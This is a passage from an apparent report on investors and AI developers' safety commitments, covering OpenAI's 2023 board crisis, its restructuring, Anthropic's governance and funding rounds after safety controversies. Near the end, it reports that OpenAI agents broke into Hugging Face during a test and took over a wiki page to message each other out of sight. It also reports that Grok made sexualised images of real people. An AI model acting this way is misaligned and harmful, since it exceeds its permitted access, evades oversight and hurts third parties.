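After Altman's return, the sale went ahead. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, said that OpenAI was "the same or better off" than before the dismissal and deserved the $86 billion valuation. The sale closed in February 2024. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the valuation as $80 billion, which is too rounded to show whether the crisis lowered the price.

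The threat of a lawsuit was much weaker. Minor Myers, a law professor, told Tong and colleagues, "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor" at OpenAI. Another law professor, Paul Weitzel, thought investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because courts give directors wide latitude, even when their decisions turn out badly. A lawsuit would also have taken months or years, and most of the staff could have left by then.

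The employees' letter combined these pressures. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) reports that 91% of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 700 people, signed it. They could threaten to leave because Microsoft would hire them, and they stood to lose a lot of money if Altman did not return. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders", meaning groups that have a claim on a company's future profits and can also cripple it by withdrawing something it needs. OpenAI had protected its board against ordinary shareholders, who cannot so easily cripple a company in this way.

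The employees may have acted mainly for reasons other than money. Many had worked with Altman for years, and the directors had given them little explanation. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had already contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Loyal employees usually owned shares too, so the letter cannot show how many would have signed it without a financial stake.

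Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Summers became a director anyway. Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

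### What Microsoft's share price shows

Microsoft's shares traded throughout the crisis and quickly fell and recovered. The table combines prices from *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023) with daily changes from CNN (2023).

| Time | Share price | Change since previous row | Value of Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's close | About $376 | | $2.79 trillion |
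| Friday, just before the announcement | $373 | −0.8% | $2.77 trillion |
| Friday, minutes after it | $367 | −1.6% | $2.73 trillion |
| Friday's close | About $370 | +0.8% | $2.75 trillion |
| Monday's close | $377.44 | +2.1% | $2.80 trillion |

The announcement almost certainly caused the drop in Microsoft's stock on Friday afternoon, because the stock of such a large company seldom loses 1.6% within minutes for no reason. The drop reduced Microsoft's market value by about $45 billion. Its 49% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42 billion at the planned sale price, and less if the cap on its profits mattered, so the stake alone would explain the drop only if investors had written off all of it.

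Microsoft's shareholders were probably more worried about the products it had built on OpenAI's models than about its investment in the company. *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) found no significant share-price response to Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, but a significant rise when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine and browser.

Monday's rise is harder to interpret. Jones calculated that Microsoft had gained $63 billion in market value by midday, and credited Nadella's decision to hire Altman. But technology shares generally rose that day, and Nvidia gained about 2.3%. If Microsoft would have risen by 1% anyway, the hiring added at most about 1.1%, or $30 billion. A rise of that size would not be statistically significant, given the daily variation assumed earlier for a large parent company.

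Neither move measures investors' opinion of OpenAI's safety. On Monday, Microsoft's shareholders expected Altman and perhaps hundreds of his colleagues to work for Microsoft. They would have welcomed that whether they thought the board had been protecting the public or had made a mistake.

### Whether the dismissal was about safety

In their public statement, the directors accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not mention safety. On Saturday Lightcap told staff that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and described it as a breakdown in communication. Shear, whom the directors had appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

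Sutskever had given the other directors such evidence in a long memo, which they relied on in part when they voted. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Sutskever testified about the memo in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission.

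Toner described a similar problem but focused more on the board's ability to supervise Altman. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that there was "no one single cause" for his firing, and that the directors objected to a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from screenshots on social media. Toner said this showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions affecting its mission. Altman responded that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months.

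Toner had made a more direct connection to safety in May 2024, when she said on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. If so, the directors could not tell whether those processes worked. Her complaint about oversight is serious, but it does not mean that OpenAI had dropped a published safety commitment.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the previous directors' original statement accurately gave their reasons. It also found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required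 his removal. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that the directors had not expected the decision to destabilise the company.

The review is important evidence because WilmerHale interviewed people on both sides. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the board that commissioned it would not have existed without Altman's return. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

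WilmerHale could be right that no dangerous product prompted the dismissal, and the directors could also be right that they could not supervise a chief executive whose word they did not trust. Sutskever's memo suggests that safety was at least part of his own concern.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jurors therefore never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

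### Overriding a safety check or rescuing a company

Many commentators concluded that investors had overridden a safety check. On 22 November, Fortune (2023) wrote, "Looks like the money won", and predicted that OpenAI would move further from its "safety-first roots". The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that venture capitalists and Microsoft now controlled the company, regardless of its legal structure.

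The timing supports this view. Nadella was proposing a plan to Altman less than a day after the dismissal, before he could have investigated the directors' complaint. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella testified that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to ensure "that OpenAI doesn't blow up". If the directors had a good safety reason, Microsoft acted without finding out what it was.

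Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, blame the directors more. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could pursue a social mission without its owner's consent. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling its products in Israeli-controlled territories. Its owner, Unilever, faced lawsuits and divestment, then transferred rights that allowed the sales to continue. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the board hurt investors and failed to achieve its aim. They argue that OpenAI's directors did the same by endangering the company, losing most of their seats and weakening the safety mission. Several prominent safety researchers later resigned.

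On this view, investors were resisting a badly explained decision that could have destroyed the company. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement, and he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever voted to bring Altman back, a change of mind he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

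The two interpretations differ mainly on what would have happened if the directors had published detailed evidence. Some employees might have refused to sign the letter, which would have made Microsoft's offer less powerful. Microsoft and the venture firms would still have had the same money at risk. The directors' poor explanation probably made their defeat quicker and more complete, but they might have lost even with a good one.

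### Power without a vote

The crisis shows that investors without voting rights can help reverse a board's decision when they control something the company cannot quickly replace. Microsoft had more power than the venture firms because it could offer every employee a job, while they could complain, consult lawyers and write down their shares. Without Microsoft, the venture firms' main influence would have come through the share sale, and employees who wanted to leave would have had to find other employers willing to match what they were giving up.

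Microsoft's leverage also depended on being OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. In early 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that the company had moved from one provider to several, which she said made it more resilient. The same threat would be weaker now, although OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval to restructure in 2025.

Because no safety commitment changed, the case provides little evidence of how investors respond when a developer weakens one. Even investors who cared a lot about safety might have wanted Altman back if they expected the staff to otherwise continue the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

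Investors would also find it harder to use the same tactics to defend a safety commitment. In November 2023, investors and employees wanted the same thing, and employees applied most of the pressure. Suppose instead that a developer drops a promise to delay risky models, and its shares become 5% more valuable. An investor who objected would be asking employees to give up part of their wealth. Some might agree because they cared about safety, but the prospect of a profitable share sale would now give them a reason to stay quiet.

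## What investors demand in contracts, votes and politics

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors helped reverse a decision by its board, although they had no vote on it. Eleven months later, they made new funding conditional on a change in the company's legal structure.

### Money that depended on restructuring

In OpenAI's October 2024 round, investors bought convertible notes, loans that turn into shares under agreed conditions. The notes would convert if OpenAI became a for-profit company and lifted its cap on investors' returns, according to NE Herald's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI secures $6.6 billion funding with investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not made the change within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*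 describes a narrower right, under which only some investors could renegotiate or take back funds.

OpenAI also asked investors in that round not to fund its rivals, ITPro reported. An investor who agreed could not respond to a broken safety promise by moving money to a more careful developer. Fidelity and MGX both joined the round and appeared on Anthropic's list of investors in February 2026, so the restriction either did not last or did not bind everyone.

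OpenAI capped its first outside backers' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap limited how much investors could gain from taking risks. In the earlier example, a stake had a 10% chance of returning twenty times the investment and a 40% chance of returning the original sum, and dropping a safety promise raised its expected return from 2.4 to 2.54 times the investment. With a cap of ten times, the expected return would rise only from 1.4 to 1.44. A cap below six times would make investors prefer to keep the promise, but nobody would buy the stake because its expected return would be less than its price.

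Investors had a commercial reason to want the cap removed, and some had reportedly declined to invest because of it. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide as much money as the company wanted, according to Fortune (2024).

SoftBank set a tighter deadline when it agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank planned to contribute $30 billion but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of the year. Missing the deadline could have cost OpenAI a quarter of the round unless it found other investors. As in 2024, investors would receive notes that became ordinary shares after the restructuring, according to NBC Philadelphia.

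None of the reported conditions concerned testing, safeguards or when OpenAI would hold back a model. The contracts may contain unpublished safety clauses, but an investor who won one would have had good reason to publicise it.

### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI could not restructure on its investors' terms alone, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise its charitable assets. Its December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with shares and charitable work but little control over the business. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October.

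| Matter | Result of the restructuring | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Ordinary shares with no cap | Investors |
| Control of the business | The nonprofit appoints and removes every director | Attorneys general |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission | Attorneys general |
| Model releases | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt them | Attorneys general |
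| Overlapping boards | At least two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the business's board | Attorneys general |
| Later changes | OpenAI must give notice before restricting the nonprofit's powers | Attorneys general |

A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) bars its directors from considering shareholders' returns when they decide a safety question. Directors of most public benefit corporations balance those returns against other interests. If delaying a model would cost $5 billion, OpenAI's directors could not count that loss to shareholders as a reason to release it. They could still evade the rule by arguing that OpenAI needs the money to pursue its mission.

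OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release. The memorandum made this voluntary arrangement a condition of the state's consent. The committee can halt a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). But it has to step in to do so, because under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group gives advice.

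Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but she worried that many directors sit on both boards and that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

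*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) describes a requirement that addresses part of this problem: at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, must stay off the business's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the nonprofit's rights, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

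SoftBank's conduct suggests that investors could accept these conditions. The Information reported that SoftBank approved its final $22.5 billion before OpenAI had finished restructuring. SoftBank paid in full on 26 December 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Perhaps it thought the nonprofit would rarely halt a release, or valued uncapped shares so highly that the conditions hardly mattered.

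### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed the company's main safeguard themselves. Anthropic explained that its status as a public benefit corporation does not make its directors answer to the public. In 2023 it therefore introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the trust.

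Before the listing, outside investors chose one of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists two seats filled by ordinary shareholders, one by holders of voting preferred shares and four by the trust. In early October 2026, a vacancy in one of the trust's seats left the trust without a working majority, because its appointees held three of the six occupied seats and the chief executive could break a tie.

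A supermajority of investors could also terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026), which described Fried and Reiter's research before Anthropic published its prospectus. Fried and Reiter preferred this arrangement to OpenAI's structure because it gave investors a way out if the trustees damaged the company. Anyone relying on the trust to protect safety would see this power as a weakness.

Anthropic divided its shares into five classes for the listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

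| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
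| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share lets them choose every director the trust does not, so investors no longer control any board seat. The share carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

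Amazon and Google have other kinds of influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, while Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google cannot vote against delaying a model, but Anthropic might lose funding if a delay made it miss a target. Similarly, $35 billion of Amazon's deal with OpenAI depends on a listing or a technological milestone.

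### Who can overrule a safety decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But if the assessment relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. This gives the trust a direct say in one situation where a developer is especially likely to be tempted to loosen its rules.

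Accounts of the trust's wider powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts could be right if Bilanz was referring to special approvals like those in the safety framework. To stop a release not covered by such approvals, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

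KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to supervising a company than to judging AI safety. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

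Public shareholders can't overrule anyone and have little power to enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and must keep that stake throughout the case. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and a fifth of its shares had no vote, that stake would be worth about $80 billion. The company, the trustees and the founders' company can enforce the agreement separately.

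Ordinary investors therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic keep or abandon an expensive safety commitment. Its founders seem to have worried mainly that investors would make it abandon one. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure.

### Whether weaker rights lowered the price

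Investors may have accepted these limits only at a lower price. In June 2026 Axios suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because of its public benefit status. Before the prospectus came out, analysts at PitchBook (2026) considered founder control and the future of the trust important unknowns. One person Fortune interviewed thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement if the company's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation.

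No public evidence shows that either company accepted a lower price because of its structure, but any discount could be quite small. Investors value votes mainly as a way to replace bad managers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Anthropic will be run so badly that new managers would raise its value by 20%. The power to replace the managers would then be worth about 1% of the company, or $10 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. A discount of that size would be undetectable in a private funding round.

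Evidence from other listings doesn't settle whether investors pay less for shares with weak votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors might have paid less at first for shares with weak votes and earned more later. But founders of unusually promising companies can also insist on keeping control, which would produce the same pattern.

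OpenAI's 2024 funding round is also inconclusive. Its investors could reportedly recover their money if the restructuring failed, so they may have paid more for the notes than they would have for ordinary shares in the old structure.

### Gulf funds

Sovereign funds raise another concern, because an authoritarian government might gain influence over AI through its investments. In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. But a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares.

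In July 2025 *WIRED* published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

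Amodei distinguished between selling shares and building data centres in the region, because a government that hosts the computers used to train powerful models could seize them or threaten to cut off access, whereas a small shareholder has no such control. He still worried that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments "soft power" over Anthropic, making later demands harder to refuse. He proposed to raise as much as possible without agreeing to such demands, and to hold firm if investors made them.

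He also blamed competition. Anthropic had wanted all American developers to stay out of the region, but others had not, and he thought that abstaining alone would only hurt Anthropic. Developers that loosen their safety frameworks make the same argument. But the decision was not safety backsliding as defined in this report, because Anthropic had never published a promise to refuse Gulf money.

Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX followed in February 2026. MGX had already invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and Emirati investors helped lead OpenAI's autumn 2026 round. OpenAI also agreed in 2025 to help develop a large data-centre site in Abu Dhabi, the kind of project Amodei had argued against.

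xAI accepted money from across the Gulf. Its backers included MGX, the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman, and Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company partly owned by the state. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI, and its stake became SpaceX shares.

There is no public evidence that any of these funds attached safety conditions to their money. The known restrictions on Gulf involvement mostly came from the US government, which wanted to control who could use advanced chips and to keep the chips from reaching China. These restrictions protect national security, but they do not require a developer to test its models or keep its safety framework.

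### Votes at listed backers

Shareholders in the listed companies that back OpenAI and Anthropic can put their demands to a public vote. The table shows the voting results for four proposals on AI.

| Company | Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on the risks of AI misinformation | 21% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI risks | About 10% |
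| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on the risks of AI misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

Alphabet's result understates outside support, because its founders control just over half the votes. If they opposed the proposal, more than a third of the other votes were in favour. At Microsoft, the proposal on training data may have done better because misuse of data can lead to lawsuits against the company, while the public bears most of the harm from misinformation. The two proposals also had different sponsors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

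Such proposals are usually advisory, and boards can ignore even those that win a majority. They are therefore much weaker than the binding votes in Broccardo and colleagues' model. None of the four asked a company to use its stake in OpenAI or Anthropic to defend a safety commitment, so a shareholder could have supported all four and still wanted the developers to release models faster.

Some large funds have published their own expectations for how companies handle AI. In August 2023 Norway's sovereign fund called on boards to understand AI and take responsibility for how their companies use it. It also asked companies to be open about their systems and manage the risks, including through human oversight. Nearly all of the fund's shareholdings are in listed companies, so before Anthropic's listing it could influence the leading private developers mainly through backers such as Microsoft.

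Pension funds can also buy private shares. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested in Anthropic in September 2025 without announcing any safety conditions. Like other diversified owners, pension funds have reason to worry about damage to the wider economy, and they will be paying pensions for decades.

### Pledges and political spending

In November 2023, about 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary responsible-AI commitments written by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. They agreed to make reasonable efforts to encourage the companies they fund to forecast risks, test products for safety and be open about how their systems work. They also agreed to consult the commitments when choosing investments. The commitments had no penalties and did not oblige a firm to turn down a company that ignored them.

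Some investors and founders objected even to this pledge, saying it would burden start-ups and invite regulation. A few founders said they would avoid the firms that had signed it. A venture firm that asks for safety commitments can therefore lose deals to one that doesn't.

Other venture investors have put far more effort into opposing safety laws. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and xAI, campaigned against it, as did the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

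In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million pledged. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side of the debate.

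Opponents of state laws argue that fifty sets of rules would hurt small companies most, and Andreessen Horowitz funds many of those. Laws can turn voluntary promises into enforceable ones, so defeating them means developers face fewer legal consequences for breaking promises. The campaigns do not prove, however, that opponents want developers to drop voluntary commitments. For the investors, spending $100 million, or 0.01% of the value of a trillion-dollar company, could pay for itself even if it changed the rules only slightly.

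### Whether any investor has withdrawn over safety

No investor in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI seems to have publicly sold its shares or pulled out of a funding round because the company weakened a safety commitment. Apple withdrew from talks to join OpenAI's October 2024 round, but did not publicly cite safety concerns. Elon Musk broke with OpenAI over its mission, but he had been a donor rather than a shareholder and went on to found a competitor.

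Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who has long funded research on AI risk, came closer to public dissent. In 2023 he praised Anthropic's focus on safety but worried that funding another developer had helped dangerous technology spread. His doubts were about the whole enterprise, not any broken promise by Anthropic.

Press reports in February 2026 said that 1789 Capital, a venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, had decided against investing in Anthropic for ideological reasons, including the company's support for AI regulation. This is the clearest reported case of an investor refusing to invest, and it was not a response to weakened safety commitments. Anthropic still raised all the money it wanted in that round.

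## Funding rounds that followed safety controversies, 2024 to 2026

No investor seems to have publicly abandoned OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI over a weakened safety commitment, but those who stayed could still have paid less for their shares. The table pairs the main safety controversies at the three developers since 2024 with the next price investors paid. Valuations include the new money except in OpenAI's latest round.

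| Controversy | Next price | Amount | Valuation | Change since last price | Lead or main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safety researchers leave, May 2024 | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | +83% | Thrive Capital |
| OpenAI: looser Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | October 2025 (staff share sale) | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | +67% | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price |
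| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | November 2026 (first part of round) | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | +47% | UAE investors, Coatue |
| OpenAI: California lawsuit, November 2026 | Same round, still open on 1 December | None reported | $1.25 trillion | None | As above |
| Anthropic: more flexible safety policy, October 2024 | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | About +230% | Lightspeed |
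| Anthropic: narrower security standard, May 2025 | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | +198% | Iconiq |
| Anthropic: pause pledge dropped, February 2026 | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | +154% | Several investment firms |
| xAI: missed framework deadline, May 2025 | January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion | About +104% | No named lead; Valor, StepStone and Fidelity took part |
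| xAI: Grok image scandal, January 2026 | February 2026 (sale to SpaceX) | Whole company | $250 billion | +9% | SpaceX |

Each round was priced higher than the company's previous one, but with growth this fast, investors could still have applied a discount for the controversy. In several of these cases, the price had already been set when the news broke, so investors could not adjust it in response.

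### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The price of OpenAI's October 2024 round had not been set when the company dissolved its team for controlling very capable AI in May. The press first reported talks about the round in late August, so investors had three months to consider the departures. In the last week of September, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior research leaders also resigned, though none of them publicly cited safety concerns. Investors completed the round a week later at about the valuation already under discussion. Since these resignations did not stop them, the loss of a research team in May was unlikely to have put them off.

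OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two weeks after SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in the company at a $300 billion valuation. The revision came too late to affect that agreement, but much of the money had yet to arrive, and other investors could still decide whether to join. In August, a group led by Dragoneer invested $8.3 billion at the same valuation. Investors reportedly offered about five times as much as OpenAI accepted, so the company could easily have replaced any who objected to the looser framework.

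That demand probably had little to do with the framework. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) had roughly doubled since the start of the year, so a price set in March looked cheap by August.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main safety commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic originally committed not to train or release models beyond certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards, even if that meant pausing. It has revised the policy several times. Anthropic described the October 2024 version as more flexible. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

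The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. It instead promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving safeguards, but left itself much freer to continue without those safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic announced its $30 billion February round, led by GIC and Coatue, 12 days before the revision, so those investors had no public change to react to. Management may have told some of them that a revision was coming. In that case, the February price already reflected it, and the May price would show no further response.

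The May round is the first that could have shown an investor response to Anthropic's weaker safety policy, but another event makes any response hard to isolate. In the same week that Anthropic revised the policy, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Investors who disliked the weaker policy might have admired Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, while those who welcomed the extra freedom might have worried about losing government customers. The May price reflects any such reactions as well as Anthropic's extraordinary sales growth.

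### xAI's two late tests

xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework on 10 May 2025. By 1 July it had nevertheless raised $10 billion, half of it debt, without publishing a valuation. The first clear price came in January 2026, long after it had published the framework. By then xAI owned the social network X, and the previous valuation of $113 billion covered both businesses.

Around the turn of the year, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. xAI announced its $20 billion funding round on 6 January, during the scandal. But newspapers had reported a valuation of about $230 billion in November, so investors had almost certainly agreed the terms before the images spread. They could still have tried to withdraw in the first days of January, but the round closed $5 billion above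 its original target.

Most of the official response came after the funding round. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the following weekend, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February at a valuation 9% higher than in January. This price is weak evidence of how investors responded, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. A higher valuation for xAI gave its shareholders a larger share of the combined company at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders, and no outside buyer had to agree that xAI was worth that much.

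### The Hugging Face break-in as an investor event

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of investors' response than any of these, because they had several weeks to absorb the news before discussing a new price. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had not announced any change to its safety commitments, so the break-in was an accident rather than safety backsliding, but it showed investors that the company could lose control of its own systems.

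On 4 September, just before the talks became public, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki page and used it to message each other (described in Forlini, 2026, *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*). OpenAI confirmed that it had known about this and not reported it. Concealment should worry investors more than an accident, since they rely on management to tell them about problems.

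Within two weeks, the press reported that investors had approached OpenAI offering to buy shares at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. That was 41% above the March valuation and 29% above the trading platform Caplight's July estimate. According to Dina, the investors had started the talks, and OpenAI thought the offer too low because of demand for its coding tool, Codex, and its newest models. The break-in may have lowered the offer, but investors alarmed about a company do not usually seek to buy more of it at a much higher price.

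California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleged the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By then OpenAI had collected the first $11 billion of its autumn round, so the lawsuit cannot explain the price those investors paid, but it could have discouraged others from joining later. Because the price was fixed, an investor who grew more worried could only commit less or stay out, and the result would be an unfilled round rather than a lower valuation.

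Even an expensive defeat in court would cost OpenAI only a small part of its value. In October, a court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a New Mexico case for misleading the public over Facebook data. The same payment would equal 2% of OpenAI's valuation, so investors who thought it had a one in five chance should lower their valuation of the company by 0.4%. A court order limiting how OpenAI tests or releases agents could do more damage, because it would affect future sales.

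### Allowing for revenue growth

A company's valuation can rise even while investors are discounting it, if its revenue is rising faster. One way to check for a discount is to divide the valuation by annualised revenue, which gives the revenue multiple, or what investors pay for each dollar of yearly sales. Investors treat annualised revenue as the clearest signal of demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The valuation should exclude newly raised cash, because that cash produced none of those sales.

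In March 2026 OpenAI was worth $730 billion before the new money and was earning about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year:

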